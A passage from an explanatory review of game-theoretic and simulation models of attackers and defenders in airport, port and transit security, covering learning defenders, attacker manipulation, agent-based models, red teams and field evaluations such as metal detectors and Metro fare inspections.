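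They first assume that the defender learns the types and intensities after each round. The obvious method, using whatever policy would have done best so far, is predictable, so an opponent can exploit it. At the two gates, the 50% policy has the better record if more than two-thirds of past attackers were opportunists, and otherwise the 75% policy does. An opponent who knows this can send a saboteur whenever the defender is about to use 50%, and an opportunist whenever she is about to use 75%. The mix then stays close to two-thirds opportunists, and she loses 2.5 per round on average. She would have lost only 2 per round by keeping to either policy, so her average regret stays at 0.5 however long she plays.

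Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to the past record, as *Learning in Auctions* does. They also write a mixed-integer linear program that finds the best policy for the noisy record. In the largest game of their speed test, with nine targets and three types, this program took 0.41 seconds on average, while solving a separate linear program for every combination of responses took nearly ten minutes.

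The harder case is a defender who sees only the total number of attacks on each target. Chen and colleagues use the fact that the candidates' losses are related. At the two gates, the following holds for both types, and therefore for any mix of them:

loss with 100% at A = 0.5 × loss with 50% at A + loss with 75% at A

The defender can therefore estimate how the 100% policy would have done without trying it. In general, the defender can estimate every candidate's loss from a small set of basis policies, whose number is at most the number of types times the number of intensity levels. The method improves from T^(2/3) to √T by using the result of every round instead of waiting for a block of tests.

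Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on square-root growth in their model, even if the defender learns everything about the attackers after each round. In their proof, a coin toss in each round determines the difference between two policies. After T tosses, one policy will typically be ahead by about √T, and the defender could not have known in advance which one.

The result is about information rather than computing time. The method for limited feedback has to list all the candidate policies, and the paper's upper bound on their number is about 59 billion for eight targets and four types.

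### How the methods did in simulations

Chen and colleagues tested the limited-feedback method in a game with two targets and two attackers per round. The mix of types and intensities changed every 250 rounds. They generated ten sequences of attackers and ran the method 32 times on each.

After 10,000 rounds, total regret averaged 1,000, or 0.1 per round. The defender's payoff in each round lies between −2 and 2, and the theoretical limit on total regret for these settings is about 8,000. The chance of choosing the best policy was 95% by round 1,000 and 98% by round 2,500. The latter is close to the maximum, because the method uses about 5% of rounds for tests, half of them with an inferior policy.

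This was a fairly easy test, since the same policy was best before and after every change in the mix. The simulation shows that the defender can learn from total attack counts, but it doesn't show how well she would cope if the best policy changed.

The researchers also built sequences to mislead a defender who relies on the past record without adding noise. In one, the defender chose the wrong policy in five of every 13 rounds. In two set-ups with a single attacker type, the earlier method of Chen, Ji and Han, which ignores changes in intensity, did better than the new one. Chen and colleagues explain that the earlier method settled on one fixed policy, which happened to be nearly the best for those sequences.

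### What the guarantee leaves out

Low regret means doing nearly as well as the best fixed policy, which can be a poor standard when attackers change. Suppose 100 opportunists come to the gates, followed by 100 saboteurs. The best fixed policy is 75% at A, which loses 375 in total. A defender who used 50% at A for the first half and 75% for the second would lose only 300. A method with no regret could lose 25% more than that.

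These methods also require the defender to know the payoffs of every attacker type on her list. They replace guesses about how common each type is, but still rely on experts' judgement about what attackers want. The defender must also observe successful attacks, so border officers at Calais could not apply them directly to their own records, because they do not see the stowaways who get through.

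The most serious limitation in a security setting is the assumption that each attacker responds only to the current policy. Regret compares the outcome with what the same attackers would have done under another policy, which assumes that they would still have come. But a policy that catches more smugglers this month may change who tries next month. With limited feedback, the proofs also assume that the whole sequence of attackers was fixed before the first round. When the defender learns the types, Chen and colleagues allow the sequence to depend on past rounds, but still measure regret against the sequence that actually occurred. Kar and colleagues built SHARP partly because people change their behaviour after earlier successes and failures.

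### Attackers who give false responses

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning may choose a worse target now to influence her later policy. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who consistently behaves as if he had different payoffs.

At the two gates, a defender who has learned an opportunist's true payoffs guards each gate half the time. He attacks B and gains 2, and she loses 1.5. If he instead imitates an attacker whose gains equal her losses, 6 at A and 3 at B, she concludes that the game is zero-sum and guards A two-thirds of the time. The attacker he is imitating would be indifferent between the gates, so the opportunist can attack B without revealing the deception. He then gains 2.67, and she loses 2.

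The defender has ended up with her maximin policy, which maximises her worst-case payoff. She could have calculated it from her own payoffs without observing any attacks. Gan and colleagues prove that if the attacker can imitate any type, misleading the defender into a maximin policy is always one of his best deceptions.

This is because the defender can always guarantee herself at least her maximin payoff, which at the gates means an expected loss of no more than 2. Whatever she learns, an attack at A will therefore face coverage of at least 2/3, and an attack at B coverage of at least 1/3. The maximin policy sets both gates to these minimums, so the attacker can choose whichever gate he prefers, and no other lie can give him a better option.

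### Committing to a rule for using what is learned

The lie works because the defender always uses the policy that looks best for the payoffs she has learned. Gan and colleagues propose that she commit to a different rule that assigns a policy to each attacker type she might think she faces. The attacker knows this rule when he chooses which type to imitate.

Suppose the defender knows that the attacker is either an opportunist or a zero-sum attacker. If he behaves like an opportunist, she guards each gate half the time. If he behaves like a zero-sum attacker, she guards A 66% of the time instead of 66.7%, still guards B a third of the time, and leaves the team idle for the rest. A real zero-sum attacker would gain 2.04 at A and 2 at B, so he would attack A.

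An opportunist who keeps up the imitation has to attack A as well, where he gains only 1.36, so he does better to respond truthfully and gain 2. The defender's loss to opportunists falls from 2 to 1.5, and her loss to real zero-sum attackers rises by only 0.04.

With more attacker types, preventing one lie may make another more attractive. Gan and colleagues therefore compare rules by the share of the defender's payoff from truthful attackers that each preserves, after shifting all payoffs so that none is negative. They look for the rule that maximises this share for the type where it is lowest. For a finite list of types, their algorithm finds the best rule in a reasonable time, and every type then does best by responding truthfully.

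When the list is infinite or unknown, they suggest a simpler rule based on quantal response. If the attacker type the defender has learned would be indifferent between several targets, she makes small random changes in coverage that steer him to one of them, more often to those where an attack hurts her less. Her choice matters to an attacker who is lying about his type, but not to a truthful one. In the gate example, an opportunist who poses as a zero-sum attacker has to attack A and B equally often, so he gains 2 on average, the same as from responding truthfully.

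Gan and colleagues tested these rules on random games. A defender who ignored manipulation lost very little when the list of types was entirely random. She lost much more when they added a zero-sum attacker to the list, and the best rule sometimes recovered nearly all of that loss. Manipulation is therefore most worrying when the defender thinks the attacker may simply want to do as much damage as possible.

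The analysis assumes that the attacker keeps up the imitation after the defender has settled on a policy. Under the rule above, an opportunist could imitate a zero-sum attacker until the defender set her coverage, then attack B and gain 2.67. Switching would expose him, and Gan and colleagues leave it out because it would complicate the interaction. The assumption is reasonable for a smuggler who wants to keep using the same port, but much less so for a terrorist group that needs only one successful attack.

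### Delayed reaction to attackers who look ahead

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) also considers attackers who accept a worse result now to mislead the defender. Its approach works if the attacker values a gain today more than the same gain later. The defender waits before acting on the attacker's response, which delays the benefit of a lie and so makes it worth less to the attacker.

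Suppose the defender tests an opportunist by guarding gate A 60% of the time. The opportunist's best response is to attack B, which would gain him 2.4. If he attacks A to look like a zero-sum attacker, he gains only 1.6, which is 0.8 less. If this deception leads the defender to use the 2/3 policy from then on, he gains an extra 0.67 in every later round.

Suppose the attacker values each round at 90% of the one before. If the defender changes her policy in the next round, the future benefit is worth 6 to him today, so he should lie. If she waits 25 rounds, the benefit is worth only 0.48, less than he loses by lying.

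Waiting does not prevent every lie. If the defender tests 51% at gate A, the opportunist loses only 0.08 by attacking the wrong gate. With a delay of 25 rounds, a lie might be worthwhile in any test between 50% and 56%. The defender could therefore conclude that the opportunist's switching point is 56% and lose 1.68 per round instead of 1.5. To deal with this, Haghtalab and colleagues combine delay with learning methods that tolerate slightly wrong responses, which turns the problem of a strategic attacker into one of learning from imperfect data.

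A longer delay makes the responses more reliable but slows learning. With a delay of 50 rounds, lying could benefit the attacker only in tests between 50% and 50.4%, but the defender would wait twice as long to use each result. She would also react more slowly if the attacker's aims really changed.

The necessary delay depends heavily on the attacker's patience. If he values each round at 99% of the one before, the defender has to wait about 490 rounds, or more than nine years at one round a week, to reduce the benefit of the lie to 0.48. If he cares about all future rounds equally, no delay is long enough. The method therefore works better against individual offenders who need money soon than against an organisation that can sacrifice shipments for years to protect a route.

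## Simulating attackers and defenders as agents

The games described so far reduce an attack to one or two choices, such as a target and a time. In an agent-based simulation, the attacker is an agent who moves through a port or terminal, notices only some things, and may change his plan after a failure. Officers and passengers can be agents too. The modeller writes the rules each agent follows, and the computer calculates what happens when they meet.

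The Calais researchers proposed this method to study stowaways who learn. Suppose officers catch 80% of people who hide in soft-sided lorries and 50% of those in hard-sided ones. On the first night, 100 people hide in soft-sided lorries and officers catch 80, who all try again the next night. If they choose soft-sided lorries again, officers catch 64. If they switch to hard-sided lorries, officers catch only 40, and the detection rate falls from 80% to 50% with the same staff and equipment. Staying and switching are both plausible rules, and the modeller has to choose one.

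### One stowaway and one officer

An agent needs a goal, a way to perceive its surroundings, rules for making decisions, a memory and a way to learn. The table shows what this involves at a port like Calais and which data could help.

| Agent | What the modeller must specify | Possible data |
|---|---|---|
| Stowaway | Goal: the value of reaching Britain compared with the cost of a failed attempt | Interviews, but nothing in port records |
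| Stowaway | Perception: which lorries, fences and searches he can see | The port's layout, but not what he notices |
| Stowaway | Decision rule: when to try and which lorry to choose | Records of lorries where officers found people, which omit the successes |
| Stowaway | Memory and learning: how his own failures and other people's news affect the next attempt | Police registrations, if they show the same person more than once |
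| Stowaway | Giving up: how many failures he will accept | Almost none, because someone who disappears may have succeeded |
| Officer | Goal: the balance between finding people and keeping lorries moving | Managers' targets for searches and waiting times |
| Officer | Perception: the chance of noticing a hidden person with each sensor | Covert tests, where they are ethical |
| Officer | Decision rule: which lorries to search and for how long | Search records and direct observation |
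| Officer | Memory and learning: how recent finds affect the next search | Search records for each shift |

The officer is much easier to model because the port can observe its own staff. Airports can also test them. *Aviation Security*, by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes how TSA testers regularly try to get guns and simulated bombs past screening. Such tests give a misleading detection rate if officers expect them or if the testers don't behave like attackers. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary criticised one TSA testing programme on these grounds, arguing that tests should be independent, unannounced and similar to what a motivated attacker would do, and that GAO's findings showed the programme fell short.

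The stowaway's knowledge is harder to set. In an exercise by RAND, a US research organisation, teams playing attackers looked for the information they would need to judge whether an attack was likely to succeed. In every scenario, they failed to find some of it. A simulated attacker who knows every detection rate is therefore probably too well informed. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller (2015) reach a similar conclusion about decision rules, as the behavioural evidence suggests to them that terrorists are neither fully rational nor irrational. This leaves the modeller with many possible rules to choose from.

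Testing every combination of values quickly becomes impractical. With three plausible values for each of the nine items in the table, there are 19,683 versions of the model. Running each version for 20 simulated years, as in the first Calais tests, would mean simulating nearly 400,000 years of traffic.

### Agents that learn and anticipate

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, built an agent-based model of airport security in the 2000s. Weiss (2008), in *Dynamic Security*, describes a simulation with two agents, the attacker and the defence, that both make decisions and learn. The user or another program supplies a list of threat vectors, each of which combines a weapon with a path through the airport, such as a knife that a passenger carries through the checkpoint. According to *Development and use of the dynamic security model for airports*, the user also enters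 the airport's layout and security procedures. The simulation then shows how the defence performs against each threat vector.

This attacker can do more than the Calais stowaways, who were modelled only as labels on lorries. But the threat vectors are still inputs, so the model never tests a weapon or path that nobody has listed. It also treats the defence as one agent, which is reasonable for comparing procedures but leaves out differences between officers.

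Other agents try to predict what their opponent will do. *Optimal Blends of History and Intelligence* (Latek et al., 2015) simulates a terrorist cell and a security agency. The agency has fixed defences at each target and mobile defences that can protect any of them, while the cell can attack in several stages to overwhelm the agency's decision-making. Each side anticipates the other through recursive simulation, running a simulation of the conflict before it acts. The model also uses a cognitive hierarchy, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they think.

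The number of steps each agent reasons ahead can decide the outcome. At the two gates from the first example, a defender who expects the attacker to avoid gate A guards B, and an attacker who anticipates that goes to A. The modeller has to decide where this reasoning stops. The 2/3 policy avoids the problem because it works equally well however far ahead the attacker thinks.

### The TSA's simulated terrorists

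The TSA's Risk Management Analysis Tool (RMAT), which came from work with Boeing that began in 2004, used simulated attackers to compare security equipment. Route Fifty's *TSA rolls dice on risk model* (2007) reported that Boeing would build the tool under a no-fee agreement, using Monte Carlo simulation, which aircraft manufacturers already used in design. In *TSA Uses Monte Carlo Simulations to Weigh Airplane Risks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that attackers do not act at random, the same objection the National Research Council made to event trees.

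RMAT partly answered this objection by including adversaries with their own plans. TSA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (2011), which the US government declassified in 2024, describes two kinds. A high-skilled adversary watches the defences and exploits gaps in coverage, while a low-skilled one ignores the defences and takes the most convenient path. In each run, the adversary learns a little, acquires resources, makes basic tactical adjustments and attacks.

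The tool runs 200 to 300 simulations with the existing defences, then adds a new security measure and repeats the same scenarios. The differences in attack success and damage show how much the measure reduces risk. If each run ended in success or failure and about half of the attacks succeeded, the margin of error on a comparison between two sets of 250 runs would be about nine percentage points. That would be small enough to detect a large improvement but not to choose between two similar machines.

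In 2011 the TSA used RMAT to compare body scanners with metal detectors and pat-downs, and concluded that scanners were the most cost-effective option against bombs hidden on the body. However, RMAT calculated the chance that an attack would succeed once the adversary had chosen that type of attack. It did not explicitly include threat-shifting, the TSA's term for attackers changing their plans to get around a security measure, because the effect was too hard to quantify.

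This omission can make a measure look much more effective than it is. Suppose a body bomb succeeds 60% of the time without scanners and 20% of the time with them, while a bomb in checked luggage succeeds 50% of the time and does the same damage. Scanners reduce attack success by 40 percentage points if we count only body bombs, but by only 10 points if attackers can switch to checked luggage. In its analysis, the TSA acknowledges that attackers might switch once every checkpoint has a scanner, and suggests developing technologies that work against several kinds of threat.

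### RAND's review

RAND reviewed RMAT for the TSA in *Modeling terrorism risk to the air transportation system* (Morral and colleagues, 2012). By then, the tool covered more than 60 types of attack. According to RAND, it combined estimates of terrorists' resources, capabilities, preferences, decision processes, intelligence gathering and planning with detailed physical models of the damage from different weapons.

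The physical models had far better data than the adversary model. Hodges (2012), in *New RAND report finds TSA risk calculation numbers don't add up*, quotes RAND's judgement that RMAT's settings for terrorists' risk tolerance, preferences, knowledge and learning matter to the results but "require precision beyond what intelligence or academic research can credibly provide". RMAT also left out important psychological and symbolic aspects of terrorism.

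RMAT predicted that adding air marshals would make hijackers succeed more often, which particularly puzzled RAND's researchers. In a model with so many interacting rules, this could be an error or a side effect of how the adversaries adapt, and real hijackings are too rare to show which.

*Cost-benefit analysis of airport security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2014) reports that RAND found RMAT could only "partially meet" the TSA's needs. RMAT estimated relative risks, meaning how much one measure changes the risk compared with another, but did not estimate how large the risk was to begin with. It could therefore help rank measures against a particular attack if its settings were roughly right, but it could not show whether any of them was worth the money.

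The TSA's scanner analysis compared the damage that scanners could prevent with their cost over 13 years. A hypothetical scanner programme that costs $3 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage in an attack is worthwhile if such an attack is certain. But if the chance of one in those 13 years is 20%, the expected benefit is only $2 billion, less than the cost.

In 2014, the TSA built a tool for comparing combinations of some security measures, but GAO found that the agency still had no way to assess trade-offs across the whole aviation security system. TSA officials said the system is hard to assess because it changes constantly.

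### Using a simulation to estimate payoffs

An agent-based simulation can also estimate the damage from each possible attack, leaving a game-theoretic model to predict which one a terrorist will choose. *An Agent-Based Empirical Game Theory Approach for Airport Security Patrols* (Janssen, Matias and Sharpanskykh, 2020) uses this method to replace experts' guesses about payoffs with simulated results.

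One model includes an officer who patrols the public area of a regional airport and an attacker who wants to set off a bomb there. The four targets are the entrance, two check-in areas and the security checkpoint, where passengers queue. The attacker chooses a target and one of five five-minute periods in which to enter the terminal, which gives him 20 options.

Simulated passengers arrive for three flights that leave at the same time, so the terminal gradually fills up. Half of them have already checked in and go straight to the checkpoint. The officer picks people within ten metres at random and scores them for suspicious behaviour. If someone's score is high enough, she tries to arrest them. An attempt to arrest the attacker succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise he sets off the bomb on the spot. If she arrests an innocent passenger, they both leave the airport, which interrupts the patrol.

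These rules make the payoff depend on where the two sides meet. Suppose a bomb would cause ten casualties at the checkpoint and two at the entrance. If the officer confronts the attacker as he enters, the expected number of casualties falls from 10 to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The simulation estimates how often she will be in position to confront him. ARMOR's game for Los Angeles airport did not include the attacker's walk through the terminal.

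The officer spends an average of one minute at the entrance, four at a check-in area and six at the checkpoint. There are 66 patrols that start within a 1,000-second planning period, and they break down into 596 moves. A move means walking from one place to another, or staying in one, at a particular time. Running the simulation 500 times for each pair of strategies gave 11,920 payoffs, one for each combination of a move and an attack.

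For each attack, the game then uses the formula

defender's payoff = −(F₁ × c₁ + F₂ × c₂ + … + F₅₉₆ × c₅₉₆)

where c is the probability that the officer makes a given move and F is the average number of casualties when she does. The game is zero-sum and assumes that the attacker has observed these probabilities. Linear programs find the best ones for the defender.

| Patrol | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|
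| Best fixed patrol | −21.417 |
| Best random patrol | −20.03 |
| Best random patrol, simulated again | −19.22 |

Under the best random policy, the officer begins by staying at the entrance 87% of the time and walking to the second check-in area the other 13%. She never visits the first check-in area because she can watch it from the second. The attacker does best by entering 10 to 15 minutes into the period and going to the checkpoint.

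Randomising the patrol improves the payoff by only 1.39, or 6.5%. When the researchers simulated the same random patrol again, with 2,000 runs, its payoff changed by 0.81 and the averages for individual moves changed by up to 28%. They did not repeat the simulation for the fixed patrol, so the real gain could be noticeably larger or smaller than 1.39.

The way the payoff adds up casualties is also a problem. If a move does not overlap with the attack, the researchers give that combination a payoff of zero and regard it as neutral, but casualties count as negative numbers, so zero is the best payoff the defender can get. If several moves overlap with the attack, the formula adds their average casualties, although the attacker has only one bomb. A payoff of −20.03 therefore does not mean 20 casualties per attack.

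Suppose an attack would cause four casualties whatever the officer is doing. The formula gives −8 if she makes two moves during the attack period, but −4 if she makes one longer move. A patrol can therefore get a better payoff without protecting anyone. Weighting each average by the chance that the attack happens during that move would avoid this.

Janssen and colleagues make clear that simulating the solution again does not validate it. The test checks whether the game and the simulation agree, but both use the same rules. If real officers miss attackers whom the simulated officer would notice, both results are too optimistic. The simulated attacker also chooses his target before entering and doesn't turn back or go elsewhere when he sees an officer ahead.

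The averages also don't show how severe the worst attacks were. Two simulated attacks at the checkpoint caused 40 and 56 casualties, even though the officer followed the best patrol. An airport that cares most about avoiding such disasters might prefer a policy other than the one that minimises the average.

### What each approach takes as given

All of these methods need assumptions about the attacker, but they put them in different places.

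| Approach | Taken as given | Worked out by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Process simulation | The threat stream: how many attacks arrive and by which route | Queues, costs and the share of threats detected |
| Stackelberg game | The payoffs, and usually that the attacker chooses the best option | The attacker's choice and the defender's best policy |
| Agent-based simulation | The rules by which people perceive, decide and learn | The attacks that follow and how a chosen policy performs |
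| Delft combination | The rules for behaviour in the terminal, and that the attacker chooses the best option | The payoffs, the attacker's choice and the best patrol |

A game usually needs the fewest assumptions about behaviour, and a solver can search an enormous number of policies. An agent-based simulation can include crowds, lines of sight and false arrests, but someone has to choose which policies to test. The Delft researchers could list all 66 patrols, but the TSA's threat screening game has too many strategies to simulate one by one.

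The approaches can also be combined. For example, an agent's decision rule can be a best response or a quantal response, and a process simulation can supply the capacity limits for a game. The Delft method is most useful where the physical side of an attack is well understood but the payoffs are not. The modeller must still specify the attacker's goal, which in this case is to cause as many casualties as possible.

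Stewart and Mueller doubt that detailed models of target choice can predict much. They argue that terrorists may have reasons for choosing a target, but the choice often looks nearly random to anyone trying to predict it. They therefore prefer to calculate how likely an attack would have to be for a security measure to pay for itself. For airport terminals, they find that attacks would have to be much more common than they are to justify extra protection. This calculation avoids guessing the probability of an attack, but it still has to allow for threat-shifting, because a barrier that only moves an attack from one entrance to another has little benefit, however likely an attack is.

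### Testing attacker models with red teams

Real attacks are too rare to test most of these models, so researchers also use red teams, groups of people who play the attackers. A red team can find a plan the modeller has not considered. The National Academies describe red teaming as a robust way to assess adversaries in complex situations, provided that the players really adopt the adversary's point of view. But they note that it reveals vulnerabilities without directly showing how to divide a budget between defences.

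Researchers need many red-team exercises to test a model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of attackers will choose checked luggage, and 12 of 20 red teams do so. With only 20 teams, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

A project at CAOE, a homeland security research centre led by Arizona State University, aims to make such exercises cheaper and easier to repeat. CAOE's *Validating Adaptive Behavior Models of Adversaries for Risk Assessment* describes a comparison of several types of red teaming with a game-theoretic model and with historical attacks. The TSA is a partner, and the research team includes Jun Zhuang, who worked on the queueing games described earlier. The project also aims to validate models in situations for which there are no historical data.

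The historical comparison is important because a red team's choices can match the game's predictions even when both are wrong. If security experts choose the payoffs and similar experts play the attackers, they may share mistaken ideas about what terrorists want. A red team that also reproduces the choices in past attacks is more convincing, though attackers may behave differently once the defences change. CAOE reports that the project has produced a new validation method and guidance for the organisations that use these models, but gives no figures for how closely the red teams, the game and the historical record matched. The project is also developing software for US Customs and Border Protection to run quick red-team exercises.

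### Language models as simulated attackers

Language models could play attackers far more often than human teams can. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) argues that fixed payoffs and best-response rules cannot capture natural language, how people form beliefs, or how they adapt their reasoning under uncertainty. It proposes using language models to generate both sides' behaviour.

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) develops this idea. Each side chooses a structured prompt, which guides a language model's reasoning. The model's output then takes the place of a formula for the player's behaviour. If a player sends a message, for instance, its probability is

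P(message | what the sender knows, the sender's strategy)

and the other side responds to the message it receives. Players may not know how their opponent's model works, so the paper also considers players who act on conjectures about each other's reasoning.

The paper's case study is spearphishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular person. The language model generates these messages and simulates the interaction with the recipient. Language models suit this task because the attack consists of text. Smuggling through a port also involves physical actions, such as finding a lorry, hiding in it or loading it, and avoiding the officers on the way.

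For a port, a modeller could describe the site and the outcome of earlier attempts to a language model and ask what the smuggler would do next. The answers could replace many of the hand-written rules in the stowaway table and might include routes the modeller had overlooked. But a different prompt might change how the simulated smuggler behaves, as a different learning rule does in the lorry example. The modeller would still need red teams or records of real attempts to find out which behaviour is more realistic.

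## What field evidence shows about adaptation and game-based inspection

Simulated attackers adapt because modellers program them to. Records of hijackings, seizures and patrols give some idea of whether real attackers also adapt, and whether schedules built from game models work better than other schedules.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

The best-known evidence on adaptation comes from US airports, which began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. In 1978, the economist William Landes found that there were far fewer hijackings in the three years after the screening began, as the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* recounts. But the decline doesn't show what would-be hijackers did instead.

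To find out, Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied several kinds of transnational terrorist attack together, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. They combined two statistical methods. Vector autoregression predicts each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind, and intervention analysis adds a term for the policy. In simplified form, each kind of attack has its own equation:

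attacks this quarter = effect of recent attacks of all kinds + policy effect × D + random variation

D is 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterwards. The equation includes recent attacks because a wave of kidnappings already under way could otherwise look like a response to the detectors. If the policy effect were −10 for hijackings and +10 for kidnappings, terrorists would on balance have replaced each prevented hijacking with a kidnapping.

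Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold people inside, increased. The University of Alabama's account describes a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complex operations such as kidnappings.

Even if terrorists replaced each hijacking with a kidnapping, the detectors could have protected many people, because a hijacking may endanger a hundred passengers and a kidnapping only one person. A switch to assassinations might not reduce harm in the same way, because the attacker sets out to kill.

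Other studies also found evidence that metal detectors reduced hijackings. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared the detectors with stronger embassy security, tougher US terrorism laws and the 1986 US strike on Libya, and found the detectors most successful. In *Testing a rational choice model of airline hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world from 1931 to 2003, with the fullest information on the 828 before 1986. They used hazard models, which estimate how the risk of a new attempt changes over time, and found that metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints significantly reduced the rate of new attempts.

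The evidence that terrorists switched to other attacks is weaker. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counter-terrorism research, reports that metal detectors reduce hijackings but says only that there "may" be a shift to other kinds of terrorism. The review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to what works in preventing crime, rates this kind of airport security as "Promising" for reducing hijackings.

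Metal detectors were one of several changes in this period. According to the National Academies, the US aviation regulator had already ordered airlines to screen all passengers from February 1972 and let airlines choose between methods that included metal detectors and behavioural profiles. The United States and Cuba also signed an agreement against hijacking in February 1973. A policy term that switches on in early 1973 can't fully separate the effects of these changes.

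Quarterly totals also don't show who changed tactics. Kidnappings may have increased because hijackers turned to kidnapping, or because other groups became more active for unrelated reasons. Research on ordinary crime suggests that displacement is far from inevitable, and that protecting one place sometimes also reduces crime nearby.

### How adaptive are terrorists?

In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) argue that many terrorists are less intelligent and adaptive than people expect. They cite the political scientist Michael Kenney, who interviewed dozens of officials and intelligence agents and analysed court documents in Spain and the UK. Kenney found that Islamist militants there lacked know-how, planned poorly, made many mistakes and had a limited capacity to learn.

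Stewart and Mueller also noted that since 2001 no terrorist in the United States had managed to detonate even a simple bomb, and in the UK only the London bombers of 2005 had. That record ended with the bombings at the Boston Marathon in 2013 and Manchester Arena in 2017. Kenney's sources may also make terrorists look less capable than they are, because officials and courts know most about the plots they uncover. Stewart and Mueller accept that some attacks involve careful planning.

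The metal detector studies and Kenney's interviews don't necessarily conflict. A group needs little skill to see that every airport has a metal detector and try something else. It needs much more skill to respond to a random policy as the models assume. In the two-gate game, an attacker should choose gate A if the team is there 60% of the time, but gate B if the team is at gate A 70% of the time. Someone who could see where the team was each day would need about 150 days to tell these two policies apart with 90% reliability.

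The evidence that attackers adapt is stronger for large, visible changes in security than for small changes in coverage probabilities. Defenders therefore have reason to avoid obvious gaps, but much less reason to trust a policy that depends on attackers noticing a difference of one percentage point in coverage.

### Smugglers and falling seizures

Cocaine seizures at Antwerp and Rotterdam fell sharply in 2024. Traffickers may have adapted to tighter checks, but the European Union Drugs Agency was right to be cautious, because seizures can fall whether screening works or fails. Suppose smugglers send 100 shipments through a port in one year, and customs officers catch 40. The next year, the officers catch only 20. The table shows two possible reasons.

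| | Shipments sent | Share caught | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Second year, if screening deters smugglers | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| Second year, if smugglers hide drugs better | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

The officers see 20 catches in both cases, but the number of shipments that get through either halves or rises by a third. They could tell the cases apart by searching a random sample of containers thoroughly enough to find almost anything, which would let them estimate how many shipments smugglers had sent.

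An increase in recorded offences is just as ambiguous. Crime reports on the Los Angeles Metro rose when police stepped up patrols in 2024, according to Crosstown's *‘Public safety surge’ on Metro trains brings more crime reports* (2025), but the extra officers may have noticed crimes that would otherwise have been missed.

### Why prevented attacks are hard to count

Terrorist attacks are also so rare that a period without one is weak evidence that an inspection schedule works. Suppose an airport suffers one attack every ten years on average, and a new schedule is meant to halve that rate. The chance of a decade without an attack is about 61% if the schedule works and 37% if it does nothing.

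Deterred attacks also leave no record. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) explain in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that measuring deterrence would require knowing how many attacks did not occur because of security. An airport cannot easily run an experiment either, because switching a security system on and off on different days would be, they write, impractical at best and unethical at worst.

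Substitution makes success even harder to define. Taylor and colleagues count it as a success if ARMOR, the checkpoint and patrol scheduler at Los Angeles airport, leads terrorists to attack somewhere else, because the system's purpose is to protect that airport. A national government would have to subtract the harm at the other target from the benefit.

Researchers and security agencies have therefore measured other things. None of the following evaluations measured attacks prevented.

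| Evaluation | Compared with | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fare inspections, Los Angeles Metro | Uniformly random schedules | Violations caught |
| Counter-terrorism exercise, Los Angeles Metro | Schedules written by police planners | Expert judgement |
| PROTECT, port of Boston | Earlier Coast Guard patrols | Unpredictability and expert judgement |
| ARMOR, Los Angeles airport | Earlier practice, without a controlled trial | Firearms found and expert judgement |

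### Fare inspections on the Los Angeles Metro

The strongest test took place on the Metro's Blue Line in the summer of 2013. Passengers could board without passing a barrier, and officers checked tickets on trains and at stations. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues) describes a trial over 21 weekdays in which two officers patrolled each day for up to two hours. The officers followed a game-based schedule on 11 days and a uniformly random one on the other 10, without knowing which type they had.

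Both schedules had to allow for interruptions. An officer who stops to write a citation may miss the next train, making the rest of a fixed timetable useless. The researchers therefore used a Markov decision process, a model that specifies what to do next for every combination of station and time. After a delay, officers could request a new schedule on a smartphone. They did so 34 times during the trial, after delays averaging 12 minutes.

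The uniformly random schedule gave every possible next step the same probability. The game-based schedule accounted for passenger numbers and train times, so it sent officers to busy places more often. The table shows the average results for each half hour of patrol.

| | Game-based | Uniformly random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Violations issued | 5.03 | 3.07 |
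| Total caught without a valid ticket | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Share of checked passengers caught | 16.0% | 15.7% |

Officers caught 63% more fare evaders with the game-based schedule, mainly because they checked 59% more passengers. The share of checks that found an evader was almost the same. The schedule therefore sent officers to more crowded places, but apparently not to places with higher rates of fare evasion.

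Officers could abandon a location they thought was unproductive, and they did so on eight of the ten days with random schedules but never with game-based ones. The game-based schedule therefore did better than random choice corrected by experienced officers, which is a stronger result than beating random choice alone.

A static schedule that always sends officers to the most crowded places might have done as well as the game-based one, but Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that they had no time to test it. They expect passengers to learn such a schedule eventually, though the trial was too short to show this. It was also too short for passengers to learn the game-based probabilities and respond to them, so it did not test the central assumption of a Stackelberg game.

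The differences were statistically significant, but the researchers treated each half hour as an independent observation, arguing that officers checked different passengers each time. An energetic pair of officers could still raise the results for a whole day, and there were only 21 days, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the test result suggests.

An and Tambe explain in *Game Theory for Security* that the original fare inspection model aims to maximise combined revenue from tickets and fines, not the number of evaders caught. If inspections persuaded more people to buy tickets, revenue could rise while the number of evaders caught fell. Delle Fave and colleagues propose a controlled experiment of about a year to see how passengers react, but note that security agencies usually avoid long trials because they interfere with everyday work.

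### Counter-terrorism patrols on the Metro

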